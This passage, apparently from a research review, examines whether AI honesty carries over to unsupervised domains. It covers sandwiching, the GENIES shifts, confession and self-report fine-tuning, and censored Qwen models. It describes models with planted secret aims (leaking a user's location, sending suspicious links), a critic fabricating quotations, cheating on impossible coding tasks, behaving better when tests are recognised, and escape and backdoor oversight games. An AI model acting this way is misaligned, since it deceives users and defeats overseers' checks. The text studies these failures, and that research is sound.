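Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, for which they used ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. They also allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. These are their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game:

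| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall further as the gap between supervisor and model widens. They come from lines fitted to results from simplified games, played by models that had been told to deceive or escape, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real systems. Still, they are a reason to repeat any sandwiching experiment with weaker supervisors or stronger models before relying on its result.

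### What a success shows

A successful sandwiching experiment shows that a particular procedure let weaker supervisors get results that experts approved of. If people could apply that procedure to every important question, they might not need a model's honesty to carry over from checked questions to unchecked ones. But the experiment doesn't show that the model stays honest once supervision stops.

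In Bowman and colleagues' version, nobody trained the model, so the score measures how well the person and the model do together. A participant who asks the same question three ways and rejects an inconsistent answer gets a better result without making the model more honest. The next user, who asks only once, may get the answer the participant rejected.

Training the model on the supervisors' verdicts leaves a different uncertainty. Better supervision makes the answers that the checker accepts more accurate, but a model that reports honestly and one that simulates the well-assisted checker can still receive the same reward, and now the same expert grades too. The two may answer differently on later questions that the procedure can't cover.

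Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows that a good score in one role is weak evidence of honesty in another. The same network wrote the solutions and criticized them. As a solver it became more accurate, but as a critic it learned to dispute solutions whether or not they were right. It did this even when told to confirm correct solutions, because only successful attacks earned a reward. With a weaker judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution.

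### A test for when supervision stops

The full sandwiching design already compares a model trained by non-experts with one trained by experts. To measure whether honesty carries over, researchers could leave some questions out of the non-experts' supervision and have the experts grade the first model's answers to those as well.

In the example with the papers, supervisors would use the abstracts and selected passages to train a model on questions about methods. They would never check an answer about a study's weaknesses. After training, the supervisors and their helper models would withdraw, and the model would answer questions about weaknesses for people who had read the full papers. Three other copies would answer the same questions:

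| Copy of the model | Who trains it on methods | Who trains it on weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nobody | Nobody |
| Supervision stops | Assisted non-experts | Nobody |
| Supervision continues | Assisted non-experts | Assisted non-experts |
| Expert-trained | Full readers | Full readers |

As in the French experiment, the expert-trained copy would show whether the model had the relevant knowledge, provided its training was brief. If the copy whose supervision stopped did nearly as well, the training would have carried over. If it did no better than the untrained copy, the good results would have depended on continued supervision. The copy with continued supervision would show whether the non-experts' procedure works on weaknesses at all.

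To tell an honest reporter from a simulator of the supervisors, researchers should again include test questions that the supervisors get wrong, even with assistance. For example, an abstract might report that a treatment worked, while an appendix shows that the whole effect came from one hospital. A simulator would repeat the abstract. Researchers could also tell the model in half of the tests that an expert will check its answer, and in the other half that nobody will. If the model answered honestly less often when told that nobody would check, that would be a clear warning, though it might not believe either statement.

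None of the experiments described here included such an arm. Kenton and colleagues came closest. They trained a model on a weak judge's verdicts and then graded it against the correct answers. But the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems and gave the model no basis for treating them differently.

### When experts share the blind spot

Sandwiching relies on the experts being right. If a doctor and a patient both believe in a treatment that doesn't work, a model that recommends it would satisfy the patient supervising it and get a good grade from the doctor. A model that honestly reported its doubts would get a lower grade.

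The best reply is to choose tasks in which the grade doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. A person who has read the whole paper can point to the sentence that the supervisors never saw, and a program can be graded by running its tests. For forecasts, Cotra suggested waiting to see what happens. Researchers could have people train one model to predict share prices, train another on the actual prices over the following year, and compare the two. The later prices would reveal a mistake that professional investors and amateurs had both made.

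Cotra also suggested a check for subjects in which models surpass every expert. Hedge-fund analysts and ordinary people would get the same assistance, and each group would train a model. If the two models behaved alike, the assistance would have made up for the difference in expertise. If the same procedure also worked in several subjects and for people of several skill levels, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to fail just as models overtook the best humans.

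This reply is weaker where no later outcome shows which answer was right. Two groups with the same assistance can agree because they are both right, or because the assistance misled them in the same way. Researchers can test for the second possibility on questions with known answers by planting errors in the assistance and seeing whether either group notices, but they can't plant mistakes that they would make themselves.

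## Experiments that hold out a whole domain

In sandwiching, people supervise every kind of question, however much help they need. Researchers can also withhold supervision from one kind of question, as Christiano's grid does with tone. They know the answers to those questions but use them only to grade the model and to train a second copy of it for comparison.

### Why the comparison has to stay on one domain

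Suppose a model trained on programming gets 95% of programming questions right and 84% of history questions. As in the French experiment, the gap might only mean that history is harder, so the better comparison is with a copy trained on history. If that copy scores 85% on the same history questions, leaving history out of training lowered the score by one point, and if it scores 97%, by 13 points.

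*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world distribution shifts, includes both comparisons. A model that detects tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% accurate on slides from other hospitals. Some of that gap may be because the new slides were harder to read. For another task, finding heads of wheat in field photographs, the researchers gave two models the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference in their scores. The model trained on some photographs from the same places as the test photographs scored 63.3%, and the model trained without any from those places scored 49.6%.

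The first comparison would have misled the same researchers in another case. They used records of New York police stops to train models to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. (They opposed the policing policy and used the records as a realistic example of biased data.) The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. This looked like a failure to generalize, but the gaps did not shrink when the researchers trained models specifically on the groups and locations with the worst results. They concluded that the records were probably noisier there, perhaps because of biased policing. Labels on unfamiliar questions can be unreliable in the same way, and a researcher who hasn't trained a copy of the model on those questions could mistake a low score for dishonesty.

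### Sixty-nine shifts

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad experiment of this kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They proposed using many loosely similar shifts between training and test data as stand-ins for the step to tasks that nobody can check, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They fine-tuned reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. The largest was a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA family, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

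The study uses 69 distribution shifts, each with one set of tasks for training and another for testing. In the "extreme" shifts, the two sets are very different. A model might train on cooking and be tested on mathematics, or train on ordinary Python and be tested on a version with altered rules. The "probing" shifts each test whether the model has learned a particular wrong lesson. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model that has learned to recognize good instruction-following should prefer the lowercase answer.

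To separate failures of transfer from a lack of ability, Clymer and colleagues trained the same model on the test domain and recorded the best accuracy it reached with any of seven methods. They call this the *target-tuned capability*. It does the job of the copy trained on tone in the French experiment. They then calculated two ratios:

Elicitation = *S* / *T*

Differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

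*S* is the test-domain accuracy of a model trained on a different domain, and *T* is the target-tuned capability. *Z* is the accuracy of a rule that requires no fine-tuning and chooses the response with lower *perplexity*, meaning the one more predictable to the pretrained model.

A model trained to judge Python programming answers chose the right response to 84% of US history questions. Its elicitation, meaning its accuracy as a share of what it could reach if tuned on history itself, was 87%, which implies that tuning on history would bring it to about 97%. Training on code therefore seems to have brought out most of what the model could do in history. But each question had only two responses, so random guessing would score 50% and have an elicitation of 52%. Measured from chance, the model gained 34 of the 47 available percentage points, or 72%.

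Training on the test domain can distort the estimate of *T* by teaching a model something new instead of drawing out what it already knew. After fine-tuning, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 99% on puzzles about ranking materials by density, and Clymer and colleagues suspect it had learned a procedure for solving them. A model can also use accidental clues in the test domain. In their tests of flattery, certain prompts always went with certain correct answers, so they measured capability on a version without those prompts. They also trained on no more than 650 examples to limit how much a model could learn.

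### Good scores for the wrong reason

Models trained on the same subjects did much worse on most of the probing shifts that Clymer and colleagues tried:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (*S*) | More predictable response (*Z*) | Trained on the test domain (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Code | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
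| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | A user's mistake that the response may repeat | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

If training on code had taught the model to recognize which response follows the instruction, it should have done well on the first two tests and on history. Clymer and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognize something else that usually goes along with following instructions. The last row is an exception, and they don't explain why pattern puzzles helped there.

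The test of misconceptions is the most relevant to honesty. The code-trained model preferred a true answer to a popular falsehood only about nine percentage points more often than chance, although brief training on such questions raised its accuracy to 93.9%. The requests for wrong answers are less relevant, because a reward model fails that test by preferring a true answer to the false one the user asked for, which is hardly dishonest. GENIES measures whether models follow instructions, so its average scores don't measure truthfulness.

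The models tended to make mistakes where choosing the more predictable response would also have been wrong. Across all the shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model chose the more predictable response on 70% of test examples and the correct response on only 66%. Favoring predictable responses would explain much of the success on history, since there are many ways to get a historical fact wrong and few ways to get it right, so wrong answers tend to be less predictable.

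It is less clear that the models had learned the rule itself. If they had, they should have relied on it more after training on sets where it worked better. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.2, between how well the rule worked on a training set and how much the model relied on it. They offer another explanation, that fine-tuning may most easily pick up features common in pretraining text, such as the manner of a helpful and agreeable person, though they say the evidence for this is also weak. A model with that manner would accept widespread misconceptions, as a human simulator would.

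Increasing model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters did not solve the problem. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts and scored methods on it by average differential elicitation. Standard fine-tuning scored 4%, and the best method, which classifies responses by a direction in the model's internal activations, scored 12%. A model that matched its target-tuned capability on every shift would score about 48%, because the predictability rule already accounts for the other 52%. The two methods therefore elicited roughly 56% and 64% of the models' capability, not much more than guessing would.

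The best method's lead is also less impressive than it looks. Its largest gain came on a shift where the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing. Standard fine-tuning scored zero there, presumably because the model had learned to prefer short responses. The best method scored 63%, which adds about four points to its average, but random guessing scored 52%. On six of the 15 shifts, the best method was close to chance or worse.

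### Checked training and open-ended conversation

The models in GENIES only choose between answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write their own answers, and asked how far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves ordinary conversation. Developers train on mathematics with a mechanical check and on conversation with a reward model, so earlier comparisons had usually changed the prompts and the reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure, and most started from a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

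The prompts were competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many subjects, or open-ended requests such as advice on a school science project. The reward came either from a *verifier*, which compares the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response and never sees a correct answer. Open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare with, so one combination is missing from the results:

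| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
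| Open-ended | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on open-ended requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was weaker. Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the gain that training on open-ended requests produced on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure the quality of conversation, so the measured share of transfer depends heavily on the test.

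The change of reward explains only a small part of the difference. On mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model but replacing the mathematics prompts with open-ended requests added another 26.9 points. Changing the reward had a larger effect on the many-subject prompts, where it added 12.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because responses to those questions can differ more in ways other than the final answer.

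A model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, also judged the conversations. On both benchmarks, it compared each response with one from a version of GPT-4 and decided which was better. A reward model is trained to make much the same kind of judgement, so the model trained with it had been optimised for something similar to what the benchmarks measured, while the model trained with a verifier had not. Some of the apparent failure to transfer could be because the verifier-trained model had not learned the judge's preferences.

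As one of several checks on this, Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, score three of the models again. Gemini ranked them in the same order on AlpacaEval 2 but gave lower scores throughout, and the gap between the open-ended model and the one trained on mathematics with a verifier fell from 31.3 points to 13.0.

They also considered length, since the open-ended model wrote longer answers, with a median of 729 tokens against about 440 for the verifier-trained models. AlpacaEval 2 already adjusts for length. On Arena-Hard, the open-ended model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after scores were adjusted for length and formatting. The ordering also held for a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. With two smaller reward models, the open-ended model's scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell to about 54 but stayed well above those of the verifier-trained models.

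These checks make it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the result, but they don't rule out a preference shared by all the models involved. The smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the original, and no people graded the conversations. The benchmarks also measure which response a judge prefers, so a confident falsehood could win. The model trained on open-ended requests is a good comparison for how well a model pleases a judge, but a developer could not treat its score as an upper limit on honesty.

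### Training for good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models directly for traits such as truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). They used a language model to write conversations in twelve domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. Each conversation tests one of fifteen traits and has its own scoring criteria. In one, a user can't find a medical trial that the model cited earlier. The model is rewarded for withdrawing the claim, much as other researchers reward models for confessing errors.

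These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary training data. The baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on ordinary data. Across 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness in health, the trait-trained model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and so were three of the losses. The 44 evaluations with gains included MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier.

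That model had been trained on many domains, including AI research, so some of its evaluations covered familiar subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran two narrower experiments. In one, they left health and science out of the trait training. The resulting model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, and they describe the gains as similar to those of the model trained on all twelve domains. This is close to the comparison Christiano recommended.

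In the other experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the trait training and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. They say the breadth of the improvement surprised them at first. They report no model trained for good conduct on programming alone, so it is unclear how close this gain comes to what training on programming itself would achieve.

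A further control kept the conversations the same but changed the reward. A model rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while a model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven of them. Extra exposure to difficult conversations therefore can't explain the transfer.

### How much of the gain is honesty

The trait-trained model also refused more often, in 23.9% of evaluation conversations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, but it doesn't reveal what the model knows. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on conversations in which neither refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

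Seven of those 20 evaluations test the trained traits, using new conversations of the same kind as the training data. The average gain is 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13. On two evaluations closely related to honesty, almost no gain remains. The score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning went from 0.613 to 0.610, and the score on a test for scheming went from 0.549 to 0.551. Other honesty-related gains remain, including one of 0.072 on a test of deception about the use of software tools. Leaving out refusals may also leave out the conversations in which the two models differed most, so these figures could understate the change.

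A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, which should look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. One possible reason is that the model recognized the artificial tests. The real conversations may also have left less room for improvement.

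The evaluations did not all depend on the same judge. For example, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, and a program can detect cheating on an impossible coding task. But even the evidence a program can check is mixed. In separate runs to measure how easily a monitor could spot misconduct, the trait-trained and baseline models misbehaved about equally often on impossible coding tasks (47.3% and 49.7%).

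Jagadeesh and colleagues also question how different their evaluations are from the training data. A single tendency towards honesty might govern deceptive reasoning, cheating on code and overstating a medical finding, even though these look unrelated. They regard this possibility as both their hypothesis and an objection to their results. Their survey of 13 OpenAI models modestly supports it. Scores on 33 alignment evaluations were correlated across models more than expected by chance, but the average correlation was only 0.107. A model's result on one such test is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, and presumably to its behaviour where no test exists.

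### Stories about well-behaved AI

A second OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), found much less transfer. The researchers studied *midtraining*, an extra stage of training between pretraining and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. They took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, in which AI systems choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AI systems behave badly, and gave a third copy no midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

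The researchers tested the models on tasks that were increasingly different from the documents. The closest test used multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, so they only had to record which option the model chose. As expected, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst.

This order did not hold in open conversation. Both copies trained on text about AI behaviour did at least as well as the third copy, but they differed little from each other on most evaluations. On one, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good ones. If the researchers had trained only on good examples, the improvement over the third copy would have looked like successful transfer. That explanation is unlikely because training on bad examples produced similar results. OpenAI suggests that training on either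 kind of example made alignment more prominent to the model.

The tests least like the training tasks required the models to take actions, and included impossible programming problems and situations that tempt a model to break rules secretly. The three copies' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The study had no model trained to behave well on such tasks, so this result alone could mean that the tests are insensitive. But the trait training of Jagadeesh and colleagues did change scores on some of the same kinds of test, which makes it more likely that the training in this study failed to transfer.

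The two studies used different models and different amounts of data, and intervened at different stages, so the difference in their results may not be due to one rewarding good behaviour and the other having the model read about it. In the midtraining study, a great deal of further reinforcement learning followed the documents and may have erased their effect. That later training may itself have improved behaviour, since scores rose on all but one of the conversational evaluations as the models trained on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. One of those evaluations looks for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, using another model to read the reasoning and detect it. The rise is some evidence that training on checkable tasks can improve honesty elsewhere, but its cause is hard to know without a matched model that had no such training.

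### What makes a domain truly held out

To test whether honesty carries over from medicine to programming, the training and test examples should have nothing in common except honesty that could earn the same score. Leaving out every training example labelled "programming" is not enough, because even a few stray examples can affect the result. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples from a test of flattery, the model's accuracy on that test rose sharply.

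The format of a test can make transfer look larger or smaller than it is. A model trained on multiple-choice questions may do well on new ones because it has learned how such questions work. A model can also fail because it doesn't yet know how to present an answer. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues' verifier-trained model scored only 7.3% on the HumanEval code test. After five passes, it scored 81.1%. They attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A researcher who had stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics ruins programming ability. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing in a new format and first teaching that format to every copy of the model, including the untrained one, with questions from a third subject.

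The grader should also be new, because a model that has learned what one judge rewards will do well with a similar judge on any subject. A human simulator would pass this way. Switching to another company's model helps only if that model rewards different things. A better grader uses a check that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, such as running a program, looking up a recorded outcome or, as with the impossible tasks, counting successes that only cheating could produce.

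Pretraining text is harder to exclude, as in the French experiment. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement. They suggest experiments on tasks where models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The real next word is the ground truth and human opinion is a poor substitute for it, so an honest reporter and a human simulator should give different answers.

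Shortcuts can survive all of these precautions. In the GENIES shift from short to long responses, the model kept preferring short ones even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that preference. Researchers can't remove every such pattern from the data, but they can choose test questions where a suspected shortcut would lead to a different answer than honesty would. For the shortcuts found so far, those are questions where the honest answer is less predictable, longer or unwelcome to the user. Researchers should also report the score on those questions separately, because the code-trained model's 84% on history would otherwise have hidden its weakness on popular misconceptions, where the predictable answer is often false.

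## Experiments on admitting errors and hidden aims

OpenAI's training for good conduct rewarded truthfulness along with many other traits. Other researchers train a model in a single honest act, such as admitting a mistake, and then test it on tasks that look nothing like the training. They usually create the hidden fact themselves, for instance by giving the model a secret instruction, so they know what an honest answer about its aims would contain.

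### From wrong answers to secret instructions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, called their method *self-report fine-tuning*. They took 385 school-level questions from 12 subjects, paired each with a correct answer and a wrong one, and used each question in two short training conversations. In one, the model gives the correct answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model says it was. In the other, the model gives the wrong answer and, when asked, admits that it was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on all 770 conversations. The training covered both the model's first answer and its reply to the follow-up question, so it learned to give wrong answers about half the time as well as to admit them.

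The researchers tested the model on four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, they gave it a hidden aim and told it to keep that aim secret. In one task, the model arranged conference travel and had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and had to share the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it tutored a student and had to get the student's email address in one and send the student a suspicious link in the other. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden aim, and they asked the same question after control runs in which it had none.

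They scored the answers with a standard measure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Recall* is the share of hidden aims the model admitted to, *precision* is the share of its admissions that were true, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Before self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 never confessed, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, its F1 was 0.98, and it confessed to a nonexistent aim in at most 1% of control cases.

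The researchers also divided each aim into three details and counted how many the model revealed in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained one revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed just as much when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use. It disclosed most when the interrogation began with a multiple-choice question and became more open-ended. Without that first question, it denied having a secret more often.

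The transfer is impressive because admitting a wrong answer about biology is very different from revealing a secret instruction after a hundred turns of work. But untrained GPT-4.1 was an easy baseline to beat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details with no special training, and all of them when the researchers wrote the first words of its confession. This method worked much less well when Claude had a cover story.

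Some of the confessions may also have come from disobedience. The system prompt told GPT-4.1 to keep its aims secret, and self-report fine-tuning made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user asked for something else. In a separate test, its compliance fell from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. After the training, the model still pursued its hidden aims during the tasks as successfully as before, and it was no easier for a monitoring model to catch.

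### Admissions have to match what the model believes

Li and colleagues then changed the training data to find out what had caused the transfer. In one version, they supplied the wrong answers in the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions. The model now revealed no details of its hidden aims on any task, and on two tasks it was much less likely to admit having a hidden aim.

One possible reason is that this version had no dishonesty to correct. GPT-4.1 could already say whether such answers were true with 99% accuracy. When the researchers trained it only to give wrong answers, its accuracy fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. This training had evidently made the model less truthful about its answers, so the admissions in the full method had dishonesty to correct. If so, rewarding a model for honesty on tasks where it is already honest may do little for its honesty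 elsewhere.

Another experiment separated truth from belief. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated that answer as the model's belief. With one training set, the model learned to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, as an answer key would. The second set reversed these labels. Transfer to hidden aims mostly disappeared with the first set but was much stronger with the second, even though the second set's labels were wrong.

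This result supports the distinction between honesty and accuracy. It also complicates using verifiable tasks to train honesty, because when a model is sincerely mistaken, grading against an answer key rewards it for contradicting what it believes. Developers would need to choose questions on which the model knows the right answer, or find out what it believes before labelling its admissions.

### Supplied mistakes and the model's own

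Teaching a model to give false answers is an awkward way to make it honest. In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already makes. They asked it each question from a hard multiple-choice exam ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. From these questions they built two training sets, one with wrong answers that the researchers supplied and the model had never chosen, and the other with the model's own wrong answers.

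They tested the resulting models on new exam questions, with an answer already filled in and orders to argue for it and hide any mistake. An honest model should confess when the answer is wrong but not when it is right, so they subtracted the second confession rate from the first. They also asked factual questions that the untrained model had previously answered correctly:

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Difference in confession rates when told to conceal | Factual questions answered wrongly |
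|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 5 points | 9% |
| Trained on its own errors | 5 points | 11% |
| Trained on supplied errors | 48 points | 48% |

The model trained on its own errors stayed almost as reliable as before, but it was no longer honest when ordered to conceal. It remained honest under a milder instruction to defend the answer, which was enough to stop the untrained model from confessing. The two training methods differed most on the two tutoring tasks from the original study. When asked directly, the model trained on supplied errors nearly always admitted its hidden aim, while the one trained on its own errors did so much less often.

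The original model from *Spilling the Beans* also lost accuracy, getting 43% of the factual questions wrong when Chaurasia and colleagues tested it. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks covering advanced science, competition mathematics and expert knowledge, but Chaurasia and colleagues' questions were more like the ones the model had learned to answer falsely. Chaurasia and colleagues therefore think the method is useful only for auditing, where developers question a trained copy and give users a different one. Li and colleagues had tried this, using the trained copy to answer questions about work done by ordinary GPT-4.1. The trained copy still did far better than the untrained model, but it revealed less and no longer resisted cover stories on every task.

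Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the poor transfer. One was that the model might believe its own mistakes, so calling them false would contradict its belief. They made one training set from wrong answers the model gave 13% of the time on average and another from wrong answers it gave 65% of the time, matching the questions for difficulty. If belief were the problem, training on the rarer answers should have worked better. After training on either set, the model admitted hidden aims at nearly the same rate, well below the rate after training on supplied errors.

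The results did not fit the other explanation, that the model had learned a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers. A model with that habit would reject its own wrong answers but accept wrong answers from elsewhere, whereas both trained models rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere. The model trained on its own errors also rejected more of its own wrong answers than the other model did (47% against 27%), yet its honesty transferred less.

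Neither test is conclusive. The test of belief used a single evaluation, and supplied answers are always ones the model almost never gives, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of the model's disbelief. All the results come from GPT-4.1, and mostly from one random *seed* (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run), so another run might give a different gap. Using mistakes a model really makes is more natural and takes fewer resources, but so far there is less evidence that honesty trained this way carries over.

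### Models trained to censor

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models already trained to censor political topics, so the researchers did not have to plant secrets in them. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer or give false answers.

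To build the test, the researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They kept the 100 that one Qwen model answered least accurately, using 10 to develop their methods and 90 for the final test. To make the answer key, they had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, answer each question 20 times. The key included only facts that appeared in at least three of these answers and passed a check by a third model. This produced over 1,500 facts, including that candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue are symbols of the Tiananmen protests.

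The Qwen models sometimes stated these facts without any special training, so they had evidently learned at least some of them. Because the honesty training contained nothing about the censored topics, any additional facts the models stated afterwards must have been in them already.

Casademunt and colleagues got the best results with conversations in which a model answers a question, sometimes deceptively because its instructions require it. The user then asks whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model answers truthfully. The researchers trained only on that last reply. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two main models, revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question before this training and 73% after it. A fact counted as revealed if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. No method stopped the false answers completely.

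Training only on admissions achieved little in *Spilling the Beans*, unlike here, perhaps because GPT-4.1 already judged the supplied answers truthfully. A Qwen model might well have denied some of the deceptions in its training conversations, which would have given the training some dishonesty to correct.

In a control experiment, the researchers also trained the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions and instructions not designed to teach honesty. This worked nearly as well as training on the honesty data, which makes it harder to credit honesty training with the whole gain. A second control counts against two possible explanations, that any further training weakens censorship and that ordinary helpful answers teach some honesty too. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but used answers written by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the trained models improved little or not at all.

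The original Alpaca answers came from a Western model, so they may have moved the Qwen models away from their developers' outlook without making them more honest in general. This can't fully explain the improvement from the best honesty training, because a Qwen model wrote that training set's answers. The researchers compared the training sets on only ten development questions, so the differences are uncertain. Even so, without the Alpaca control, the whole improvement would have looked like transferred honesty.

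Prompting produced a similar result. Showing a model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions made it much more open about censored topics, but so did showing it random conversations. The researchers suspect that the extra text mostly weakened the model's tendency to refuse. The reason may not matter to a developer who only wants to get facts out of the model, but anyone hoping to predict its honesty on an unfamiliar topic needs to know it, because a method that works by weakening one kind of censorship may have no effect on other dishonesty.

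### Which honesty methods work best

In November 2025, Anthropic compared methods for making models more honest, using a varied collection of models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. There were 32 of these models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a digest of recent research. The best single method was fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

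One of Anthropic's training examples, which Casademunt and colleagues reprint, instructs the model to play an experienced mechanic who dismisses grinding brakes and warning lights. When a user asks whether it has any deceptive goals, the model reveals the instructions. Training on examples like this made models more honest about quite different secrets, but even with the added prompts they were still dishonest about a third of the time on average. This honesty rate is far below the near-perfect detection score in *Spilling the Beans*, though the two scores measure different things. The gap may also be because Anthropic's test covered many forms of dishonesty, including some that training had built into the models.

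Simple methods did better than elaborate ones, such as training an alternative honest persona. Such a persona is attractive because developers could give it its own incentives. *Split Personality Training* (2026) stores it in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the persona therefore can't reduce the ordinary model's accuracy, which self-report fine-tuning did. The same paper describes OpenAI's confession training, which asks a model for a separate confession after its main answer and rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how good the answer was.

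These designs protect the confession from pressures elsewhere in training, but the persona or confession may still inherit the model's habits. Testing a copy of the model without the honesty training would show whether there was any dishonesty to remove. If that copy already confesses accurately, a better score after training may only mean that the confessions became more thorough.

### How far planted secrets resemble real ones

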